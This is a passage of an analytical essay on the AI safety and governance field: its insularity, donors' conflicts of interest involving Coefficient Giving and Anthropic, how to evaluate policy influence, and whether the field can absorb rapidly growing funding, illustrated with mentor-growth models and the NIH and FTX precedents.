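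Their central claim is that the practices reinforce each other. They illustrate it with an imaginary student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job at an AI company because of what people there say, and then reads safety papers posted on those same forums. Forecasts and prizes would fit this pattern, since a forecast that powerful AI is close makes the research seem urgent, and a prize pays newcomers to work on questions the community has already chosen. Members then spread into companies, universities and policy organisations.

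If this is right, a ministry might consult a forecast, a research paper, a think tank and a seconded expert, find that they agree, and think it has four independent sources when all four came from one community. Personal ties make this more likely. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how the testing organisation METR grew out of a centre whose founder went on to lead safety at the US government's AI testing body and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Ahmed also says she and her colleagues have seen forum posts advising people not to mention a project's links to effective altruism.

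The study describes the community in detail but can't show how closed that community is compared with other fields, because Ahmed and colleagues chose not to look closely at parallel groups such as AI ethics researchers. They also studied AI safety as a whole, whereas AI governance includes many lawyers and former officials who came to it by other routes. The critics also had a close circle. The paper appeared in a special issue on power in AI, and one of the issue's editors, Jenna Burrell, told Hendrix that the contributors had peer-reviewed one another's work.

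Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences into safety, ethics or a mixture, and mapped who had written papers with whom. The two groups of researchers were almost equally inward-looking. Among collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%. Overall, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group, compared with about half expected from random pairing.

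These three percentages are consistent only if the calculation leaves out everyone who has published on both subjects, who made up 51% of authors with at least two papers. The percentages therefore make the camps look more separate than they are. But Roytburg and Miller found that 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the two, so much of the contact depends on a few people.

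The field's defenders say a young field needs a shared core. Until recently most academics dismissed this work as fringe, so the people who took it seriously had to train, fund and review each other. Knowing people also saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, told Transformer that when a stranger applies, he has to vet them from scratch. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other subjects.

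A cohesive group may also be better at persuading governments. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists conditions that help expert communities do this, such as access to top decision-makers and getting involved early enough to influence how people first frame the issue. It cites sceptics who doubted that experts on military AI were coherent enough to match the earlier community that worked on anti-ballistic missiles. But this defence of cohesion also supports part of the criticism, because a group that frames an issue early has the most influence when outsiders are least able to object.

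The need to publish quickly is a better reason to skip journal review than to skip outside criticism. A centre could send each policy paper to two people known to disagree with it and publish their comments alongside it, which might take two weeks. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* similarly proposes requiring researchers to share their materials publicly so that outsiders can challenge the results.

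Some evidence suggests that the field has opened up since Ahmed and colleagues began their study. Applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and university computer science departments now take a strong interest in safety. People in the field also disagree with each other more than their critics suppose. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* and found more opposition to the standard views, such as the idea that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, than the interviewers had expected. This is a small sample of insiders, though, and disagreement among them does not show that they listen to outsiders.

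Funding has widened less. The Hewlett Foundation's *Philanthropy Must Bridge AI Governance Gap Between Washington and Silicon Valley* (April 2026) described $10 million in grants on the security of new technologies. The recipients include RAND and the AI Now Institute, whose managing director had criticised tech-funded fellows in 2023. But thirteen organisations share the money, which also covers biotechnology and quantum computing. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into its programme on advanced AI since January 2024.

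### Donors with a stake in AI companies

PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, has received no money from Coefficient Giving. Its director, Holly Elmore, alleges that Coefficient Giving refuses to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests" (Transformer, *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, March 2026).

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has close ties to Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of its money, joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and used to run it, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He once shared a home with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and now works at Anthropic. In 2023 Open Philanthropy's senior officer for AI governance sat on Anthropic's four-member board.

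Responding to Politico in 2023, Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy said that its officer on Anthropic's board had no financial interest in the company. The pledge means that Moskovitz won't get richer if a grant helps Anthropic, but a conflict remains because the philanthropic budget will grow if Anthropic does well. If a grantmaker funded a campaign that stopped Anthropic from training new models, there would be less money for other grants. A pledge also can't remove conflicts that arise from friendship or marriage.

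Still, the refusal is weak evidence for Elmore's explanation. Many funders avoid protest groups because they doubt that protests work or disagree with the demand. If an unbiased grantmaker would turn down a group like PauseAI US 80% of the time, and a grantmaker protecting Anthropic would do so 95% of the time, a refusal should raise an initial 30% estimate of bias only to about 34%.

Grants to groups that want tougher regulation don't help to decide the matter either, because Anthropic also supports tougher rules and has given $20 million to a political group that backs candidates who favour them. The informative cases are those where safety and Anthropic's interests diverge. An evaluator could list the grantees that have criticised Anthropic by name and check whether Coefficient Giving renewed their grants as often as it renewed those of similar grantees that hadn't. Transformer would be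 on the list, since Coefficient Giving is its main funder and it printed Elmore's accusation.

The next conflict of interest may involve Anthropic's staff more than Moskovitz. Many employees plan to give away much of their wealth, and many know people who work in AI safety. Anthropic's revised safety framework, published in February 2026, recommends that the big companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that these bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the revision, has noted that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of non-profits that might do these reviews.

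A reviewer in that position could meet the formal rule and still have a reason to go easy on the company, because even if it owns no Anthropic shares, its budget for next year depends on people who do. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that such bodies will find it hard to resist competitive pressure without accountability mechanisms for the whole industry.

Organisations have very different rules about this money:

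| Organisation | Current rule | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Takes nothing from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions | Gifts from other employees, though METR says its practice is stricter than the rule |
| Tarbell Center, which publishes Transformer | Takes nothing from frontier AI companies and, for now, nothing from their employees | Grants from funders with ties to the companies |
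| TechCongress | Takes no corporate money | The policy views of the foundations that pay instead |
| AAAS, for its 2023 AI fellows | Took company money but gave companies no say over fellows | Fellows knew who was paying |
| Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities | Takes money from large AI companies | The conflict itself, which has to be managed in some other way |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | No published policy on gifts from AI company employees | Almost everything |

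Even the strictest of these rules could miss money that arrives through an intermediary. Coefficient Giving now invites donors who can give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, including one for AI safety. An Anthropic engineer could give to that fund, which could then support a group that reviews Anthropic. On paper, the group would have taken no money from an Anthropic employee. To close this gap, intermediaries would have to tell grantees what share of each fund comes from people who work for AI companies or own shares in them.

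In an October 2025 post, *AI safety and security need more funders*, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it holds "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. New donors can do that only if they choose what to fund themselves, rather than giving their money to Coefficient Giving to distribute.

### When critics and supporters agree about influence

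These disputes complicate evaluation because a critic and a supporter can agree on how much influence an organisation had but disagree on whether it did any good. In the counterfactual formula, they accept the same change in probability but value the policy differently.

Suppose a fellow's work raises from 20% to 24% the chance that Congress requires companies to test models for help with biological weapons. A supporter who values the law at 100 units credits the fellowship with 4. A critic who considers the danger speculative values the law at 30 units, and so credits the fellowship with 1.2. But the critic also thinks the fellow's work used up hearings that Congress would otherwise have spent on algorithmic discrimination. If that cut the chance of an anti-discrimination law, which the critic values at 100 units, from 20% to 17%, the critic subtracts 3 and gets a total of −1.8.

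Part of this disagreement is about facts. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Congress may give AI only one burst of attention, so a focus on long-term risk would crowd out everything else. The evidence on crowding out is mixed. Biden's executive order dealt with civil rights and jobs as well as biosecurity, as Wang (2024) points out in *Contesting AI Safety*, so officials didn't have to choose in that case. In the EU's code of practice, the drafters moved illegal discrimination to the list of optional risks, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied for that change, which may help explain it.

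The size of the danger is also partly a factual question. Someone who accepts Righetti's estimate of how much AI could add to the risk of an epidemic will value a testing law highly. Ahmed told Hendrix that instructions for biological weapons have been online as long as the internet has existed, and that policymakers may be spending time and money to prevent something that would never have happened.

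Other parts are about values, and more data won't settle them. Wang contrasts Biden's blueprint, which treats discrimination as a safety problem, with California's vetoed SB 1047, which concentrated on mass casualties and major financial damage, so a model could be safe by one standard and not the other. Wang also recalls Kamala Harris asking, at the time of the first AI Safety Summit, whether deepfake abuse by a partner is not "existential" for the woman who suffers it. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider defining safety research as any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, but find that safety researchers and organisations often talk as if the field were narrower.

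Public opinion is of only limited help to evaluators. A Pew survey cited in *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) found that 58% of American adults worry that the government won't go far enough in regulating AI. That counts against the view that any new AI rule is a harm, but it doesn't show whether the public would rather have rules on bioweapons or on hiring software.

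An evaluation should report separately how much an organisation changed the chance of a policy and how valuable that policy is. One team would estimate the first, using methods such as process tracing. A second group would estimate the value, and it should include people the funder wouldn't normally ask, such as a civil rights lawyer, a start-up founder and a biosecurity specialist. If the same grantmaker supplies both estimates, the result will mostly reflect what it already believed. With separate estimates, a donor could see, for example, that the panel disagrees about a testing law but agrees on training regulators to read a company's test results, and could decide how much weight to give that agreement.

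## Whether a small field can absorb rapid growth in funding

A donor who shares an organisation's aims and believes it has some influence still has to ask whether it could do twice as much with twice the money. Absorptive capacity is how much extra money a field can spend in a period before the value of the last dollar falls below an acceptable level. A research centre could easily spend more by doubling every salary, but it is harder to find new uses that are nearly as good as the ones donors already pay for. Much more money seems to be on the way, but estimates of how much vary enormously, partly because people confuse three different sums.

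### Three sums that people confuse

The largest funding estimate covers all charitable causes, not only AI governance. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) puts the charitable wealth that AI has created at $370 billion. OpenAI's non-profit foundation owns 26% of the company, a stake worth about $220 billion when OpenAI was valued at $850 billion. Anthropic's seven founders had pledged to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth about $90 billion, and Ransohoff puts the staff's charitable shares and the company's matching gifts at $60 billion. If the donors spent 10% of the total each year, they would give $37 billion annually. If both companies doubled in value and donors spent 15%, they would give a little over $100 billion a year.

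The 10% is the weakest number in this calculation. In Asterisk's published discussion *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich said that the rich gave only about 1% or 1.5% a year in earlier waves of philanthropy. At that rate, $370 billion would produce between $3.7 billion and $5.6 billion a year. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) is also sceptical, and recalls similar excitement about the Giving Pledge and MacKenzie Scott. Reich also thinks the estimate could be too low, because people who expect AI to transform the world within ten years ought to want their money spent before then. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, thinks 10% is plausible but the range of possible outcomes is very wide.

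In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, expected it to direct about $1 billion to AI that year from Good Ventures alone (*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, 2026). According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million committed in August. Berger puts the 2025 total for all causes at over $1 billion. Transformer's figure of $205 million since January 2024 probably covers only part of the AI work.

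Other funders are far smaller. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that the funder directed over $50 million in 2025, some of it to nuclear risk.

Funding for AI governance has no published total, but it can be roughly estimated. A count of the field from September 2025 lists 489 people in non-technical work. About 105 work for governments or AI companies, which leaves about 385. GovAI spends roughly $300,000 a year per staff member, including its fellowships. At that rate, 385 people would cost about $115 million a year, though many groups probably spend less per person than GovAI.

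| Sum | Size | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| New philanthropy from AI wealth, all causes | $37–100 billion a year | Whether donors will really give 10% or more each year |
| Coefficient Giving's AI commitments in 2026 | Over $1 billion | How many years the grants cover |
| Spending by governance groups outside governments and companies | Around $100 million a year | The headcount and the cost per person |

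If 1% of the $37 billion went to AI governance, the field would receive $370 million a year, and its budget would more than quadruple. At Reich's giving rates, 1% would be between $37 million and $56 million, which would raise the budget by about half at most.

### Money that depends on share prices

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made the first sum more concrete. The company sold shares at $83 each, valuing it at about $1.5 trillion, well above the $900 billion that Ransohoff had used. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three channels through which Anthropic's shares could reach charities.

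Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the company won't use these shares for lobbying or political giving, and that it has named AI's effects on jobs as one possible use. Fellowships and policy research might still qualify. Staff are a second source of funding, and about half of them have pledged shares. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. The third source is the founders' pledge, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company's filing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided who will get the money.

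Very little of this money can reach a fellowship programme soon. An Associated Press story carried by KSL reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* explains that staff could sell 10% at the listing and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must schedule sales in advance, and many must wait 60 days between making a plan and selling. The founders may have to hold most of their shares for up to a year. Many donors will also use donor-advised funds, which give them an immediate tax deduction, let them choose charities later and have no minimum annual payout.

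The amounts also change with the share price. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate of $156 billion for the first two channels at about $95 a share. finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy at $121?* (2026) gives a low of $73.85 and a price of just over $121 on 3 December, two weeks after trading began. At those prices the same shares would be worth about $121 billion and $199 billion. The value of OpenAI's foundation is also uncertain. Olson put its 26% stake at about $130 billion in October, which implies a valuation of about $500 billion for OpenAI, far below the one Ransohoff used.

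Donations from people who hold shares in AI companies make the field's income depend on the companies it studies. According to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, OpenAI brought in two organisations after AI agents hacked the developer site Hugging Face in July, and one of them was Redwood Research, a safety group that Coefficient Giving funds. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on the companies' valuations. A serious accident or a tough new law could cut share prices just when governments most needed outside experts. Having several donors protects the field less than it seems to if they all hold shares in the same two companies.

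### How many people there are to pay

The best headcount, from September 2025, is about 600 people in technical safety and 500 in governance, advocacy and similar work. A comparable estimate for 2022 was 400 in total. The number of technical staff had grown by about 21% a year since 2010.

The count covers people at organisations known for AI safety, so it misses university researchers who do similar work under another name. It lists Apart Research twice, first with 10 staff and then with 40. It includes OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the governance employers but leaves out Anthropic. It also counts 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, though one of them thinks perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerns advanced AI. The missing academics probably outnumber the people wrongly included. The figure of 40 for GovAI matches its annual report.

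A commenter on Muehlhauser's post extended the trend to about 1,400 people in 2026, and a Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that even this was probably too low. If the field has 1,400 people and each costs $300,000 a year, as at GovAI, $1 billion would fund 3,300 people for a year, more than twice the estimated size of the field. If grants cover three years on average, it would fund 1,100. The comparison is rough because technical projects also buy computing power, and because companies and governments already pay many of the 1,400. But one funder's money is now large relative to the number of people who could receive it.

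### Too few people to choose, found and supervise projects

Muehlhauser thinks the main shortage is of grantmakers, the people who find, assess and recommend projects for a funder. He writes that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money usually stays in an account for another year. His post is a job advertisement, which gave him a reason to make the role sound important, but his figures are not unreasonable. Julian Hazell, who used to work on Muehlhauser's team, estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants full-time. He called this a quick, low-confidence guess. If 50 people direct $1 billion, that is an average of $20 million each.

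Hazell says he regularly saw good proposals wait too long or get rejected because nobody had time to check them. Coefficient Giving closed an open call for governance proposals to free staff for what it calls active grantmaking, in which a grantmaker identifies something missing, outlines an organisation that could provide it and recruits a founder to run it. Muehlhauser's examples of what is missing are a credible scorecard of AI companies and more outside auditors. Active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing a grant, so the shift makes the shortage of staff time worse in the short run.

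Founders are scarce too. Muehlhauser thinks grantmakers can find more of them by searching outside their own networks, which is how his team found some of its best ones. Supervisors may be harder to find, because employers already turn away promising newcomers for lack of experienced staff to train them.

Policymakers' limited attention also restricts how much funding AI governance can absorb. Congress has only 535 voting members, and their aides won't read more AI briefs just because donors fund more. Anyone can use a technical safety method long after it is published, but a policy brief is often useful only if a particular office reads it before a decision. Returns will therefore probably fall sooner on briefs for the same few offices than on technical experiments. Returns on work for state legislatures, or for governments that now get little advice on AI, would fall later than returns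 on briefs for those few offices.

The quality of grants is likely to fall before anybody notices. When evaluators are short of time, a polished proposal from a familiar kind of organisation is easier to approve than an unusual one from a stranger. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post wrote that AI safety funders were already investigating grants less thoroughly than a year earlier, but called this a subjective impression. A bad grant can also do harm. Another commenter thinks the $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 looks terrible in hindsight, and few people at the time would have said that its main risk was wasting the money.

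### Reasons to think the field can use the money

One reader, who has worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was not convinced by Muehlhauser. He thought Palisade Research, Apollo Research, METR, MATS and the Tarbell Center could each use an extra $10 million immediately. He asked why Coefficient Giving was short of grantmakers if this was so easy to see. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives part-time recruits a month or two to investigate and then distributes millions of dollars.

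Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still want money:

- It may be looking for other donors, to avoid depending on Coefficient Giving.
- It could use the money well, but not as well as other projects could.
- It has only recently become able to spend more, and nobody has checked again since its last grant.
- It is waiting in the queue for a grantmaker's attention.

He added that the commenter might not have heard about a large grant already approved, and another reader pointed out that Coefficient Giving already supported nearly all of the five. Only the second reason implies that the field is full. The first is an opportunity for other donors, and the last two describe a shortage of grantmakers. His reply mostly supports his own argument, but it also means that a donor who knows one of these organisations well could do some good without a large staff.

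But five grants of $10 million add up to only $50 million, or 5% of the $1 billion. None of the five is mainly a governance research centre, so the list is weaker evidence about governance than about technical safety.

Another reader divided 1,400 staff by about 50 grantmakers and got 28 people per grantmaker. At roughly ten people per organisation, each grantmaker would look after only about three organisations. He also expected established groups like MATS to need only a quick review. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker, speaking personally and not for Muehlhauser, answered that the number of grantmakers should be compared with the number of people who could work in the field if somebody funded them. The grantmaker added that renewals can involve a lot of work, such as helping with strategy and key hires. This answer is fair for new projects but less persuasive for renewals, because a funder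 that is short of staff could choose to advise its grantees less.

The number of rejected applicants is the hardest evidence to reconcile with Muehlhauser's account. He wrote that Coefficient Giving had extended its deadline because it had too few applications, but a commenter later posted a rejection email saying that more than 1,500 people had applied for the grantmaker and senior generalist jobs. Both statements could be true if most applications came late, or if "too few" meant too few strong ones. Muehlhauser says that hiring rounds often end with fewer good enough candidates than jobs, and that managers' time is also scarce. He doesn't think every grantmaker needs long experience, and names four colleagues he hired during or soon after university who quickly moved a lot of money. But an organisation can take on only so many beginners before it needs more managers.

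As a rough calculation, suppose a weaker candidate would move $30 million a year in grants 80% as good as usual, equivalent to $24 million of normal grants. If supervising them takes time in which a manager would have moved $12 million, hiring them still adds $12 million. If the manager would have moved $30 million, hiring them loses $6 million. A high hiring bar for grantmakers is therefore reasonable only if managers are very stretched, or if weak grantmakers sometimes fund harmful projects. Coefficient Giving may believe both, but it hasn't published the figures that would show it.

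Money can also buy capacity. Commenters suggested starting promising people on very small grants, with larger budgets if they do well, and paying outside specialists to review applications part-time, as science funders do. Existing funders have grown quickly too. Longview went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled in the same period. Berger told Asterisk that donors with money now should spend faster, partly to build the organisations that later donors will need. He has an obvious interest in this, and Coefficient Giving also funds Asterisk. His advice is still sensible if the new organisations can find people to train their recruits.

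### A model of how fast mentors can multiply

Suppose a field has 100 people who can supervise newcomers. Each takes three fellows a year, 60% of the fellows stay in the field, and a sixth of those who stay can supervise others after three years. These numbers are only illustrative, although the 60% matches what GovAI reports for its alumni. The number of new mentors from each year's fellows is:

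100 × 3 × 0.6 × 1/6 = 30

The first 30 start work in the fourth year. If the field's budget doubles every year, it has grown eightfold by then.

| Year | Budget (first year = 1) | Mentors | Budget per mentor (first year = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 100 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 130 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 16 | 160 | 10.0 |

In the long run, the number of mentors in this model grows by about 21% a year. Technical safety staff have grown at the same rate since 2010, but the match is a coincidence, since the model could have used different numbers. A budget that doubles each year is less extreme than it looks, because Coefficient Giving's AI commitments doubled in 2025 and have roughly tripled in 2026.

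Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matters most.

| Change | Mentors in year 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 130 |
| Every fellow stays in the field | 150 |
| Each mentor takes six fellows | 160 |
| A third of those who stay can mentor | 160 |
| Fellows can mentor after one year instead of three | 220 |
| The field also hires 50 experienced outsiders a year from year 2 | 280 |
| Needed to keep up with the budget | 800 |

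Better retention hardly helps. Even if every fellow stayed and became a mentor, the field would have only 400 mentors in the fourth year, half of what it needs. The three-year wait is a much bigger obstacle. The model's most important assumption, which is unstated, is that mentors come only from the field's own fellows. Hiring 50 outsiders a year helps more than any other change in the table, though the field would need to hire more than 220 a year to keep up.

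The model exaggerates the problem in one way, because some good spending doesn't need mentors, such as paying for computing power, offering prizes for finished work, or funding an established university team with its own senior staff. The model also leaves out the limits on mentors' time, which make the problem worse. A mentor with six fellows has less time to teach each one and to do research, so the second generation may be less able than the first.

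### Three earlier expansions

GovAI is a small, recent example of fast growth. In 2025 its spending almost doubled while its staff grew only from about 30 to 40, so spending per staff member rose from roughly $200,000 to $300,000. Part of the rise came from GovAI's first fellowship in Washington and from paying fellows who don't count as staff. The rest could reflect higher pay or lower returns on the extra money. GovAI spent the money and had plenty of applicants, but neither fact shows that the extra $5 million or so achieved as much as the first $5 million. Supervision may already be tight. If GovAI's 17 researchers had supervised all 81 seasonal fellows, each would have had almost five in the year, though the real number is probably lower because GovAI uses some outside supervisors.

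A shortage of mentors also seems to limit MATS, the technical programme. Only about a fifth of the applicants who reached its last stage for summer 2026 got offers. Some of the others were presumably good enough, but MATS would have needed more mentors to take them.

The FTX Future Fund expanded much faster. It opened in February 2022, and by the end of June a very small team had committed about $130 million. It gave more than a hundred outsiders their own budgets to award as grants, which is close to what some of Muehlhauser's commenters now recommend. A few people can therefore commit a lot of money quickly, but nobody can say how good these grants were, because in November 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed, the fund's staff resigned and many grantees never received the money they were promised. FTX's administrators later asked some recipients to return money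 they had already spent. Open Philanthropy invited the affected grantees to apply for help, which worked partly because its main donor's fortune didn't depend on FTX.

A charity that hires staff because of a revocable pledge of volatile Anthropic shares would be taking a similar kind of risk to charities that relied on FTX, even though Anthropic sells a product that people want and nobody has accused its founders of fraud. In an Associated Press story carried by KSL, the director of an animal welfare charity says that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

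The third case is much larger and better documented. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in America, from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Universities hired researchers, trained more doctoral students and built laboratories, often as if the growth would continue. After 2003 the budget grew more slowly than inflation. Applications for research grants almost doubled between 1998 and 2006, and the share that NIH funded fell from about a third to a fifth.

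Young researchers suffered most. Many had started training while the budget was growing and looked for independent positions after growth stopped, when they had to compete for grants with established scientists. The typical scientist was over 40 when they won their first major grant of their own. The doubling may still have been worthwhile because it paid for a lot of research, but it would probably have done less damage to careers if Congress had spread it over ten years.

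NIH's budget grew by about 15% a year, and the agency already had thousands of experienced reviewers and supervisors. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments have grown about sixfold in two years. If donations fell in 2028, many of the people now finishing AI safety fellowships would be in the same position as young biologists in 2005, after NIH's growth had ended. Some could go to AI companies, an option the biologists didn't have, and others could go to regulators. That would limit the harm to them but not necessarily to the field. Funders can reduce the risk by promising fellowship alumni two or three years of support instead of admitting a second cohort.

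### What the answer depends on

One of the three main disagreements about absorptive capacity is how fast quality falls as spending rises. If the field's useful output is proportional to its budget raised to the power 0.9, an eightfold budget gives 6.5 times the output, and the last dollar adds 81% as much output as the last dollar did before the increase. If the power is 0.5, output is only 2.8 times as large, and the last dollar adds 35% as much. A donor who would accept half the original output from the last dollar should support an eightfold increase if the power is above about two-thirds.

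Nobody has measured how well the field absorbs more funding. Coefficient Giving could get some evidence by asking experts outside the organisation to rate the weakest quarter of the grants in its $352 million of August commitments and the weakest quarter from 2024, without telling them which are which. If the ratings are about the same, the field hasn't reached its limit. If the August grants score much lower, the funder is probably spending too fast. Only a few of the ratings would need to come from people outside the field, but without any, the exercise would mostly test whether colleagues like each other's work.

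Another disagreement is about whether delay costs more than waste. Suppose an extra dollar is worth 0.5 now, because the field is stretched, and would be worth 0.8 next year, when there are more grantmakers and mentors. Waiting is better unless there is a substantial chance that the important decisions will already have been made:

0.8 × (1 − chance that next year is too late) = 0.5

The two options are equal at a 37.5% chance. Most people would put the chance for a single year lower than that, so a donor should wait. But if a lot of new money arrives in 2027, the value of an extra dollar next year might be only 0.6, and a 17% chance is enough to justify spending now. This is Berger's argument for bridging the period before the new money comes. It is stronger for donors who expect the Anthropic money on time, and weak for grants that could do harm, since a donor loses nothing by waiting if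 the grant would have been a mistake.

The third disagreement is about outsiders, whom governance may be able to absorb more easily than technical safety can. Lawyers, arms-control officials, auditors and former regulators already know how to do much of the work, and they can learn enough about AI in months. Horizon's new senior fellowships are meant to attract them. Employers complain that experienced candidates often don't know the field or share its worries, and that candidates who do are often very junior. These complaints are partly justified, but a close-knit field will also tend to mistake unfamiliar views for a lack of understanding. An auditor who thinks the risk of AI takeover is exaggerated could still be very good at checking whether a company has kept its promises.

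Governance groups that recruit mostly from their own fellowships have about a 70% chance of being able to double their spending in two years without much loss of quality. The chance that they could use eight times their present budget by 2029, with the same recruitment and without much loss of quality, is at most 10%. It might rise to 30% if they hired several dozen experienced outsiders a year as supervisors and new donors paid for work in countries and state capitals that now get little advice. Funders could cheaply test whether outside supervisors do as well by paying ten mid-career regulators or auditors to supervise fellows for a year, then comparing those fellows' work, with the names removed, with the work of fellows whose supervisors came up through the field.
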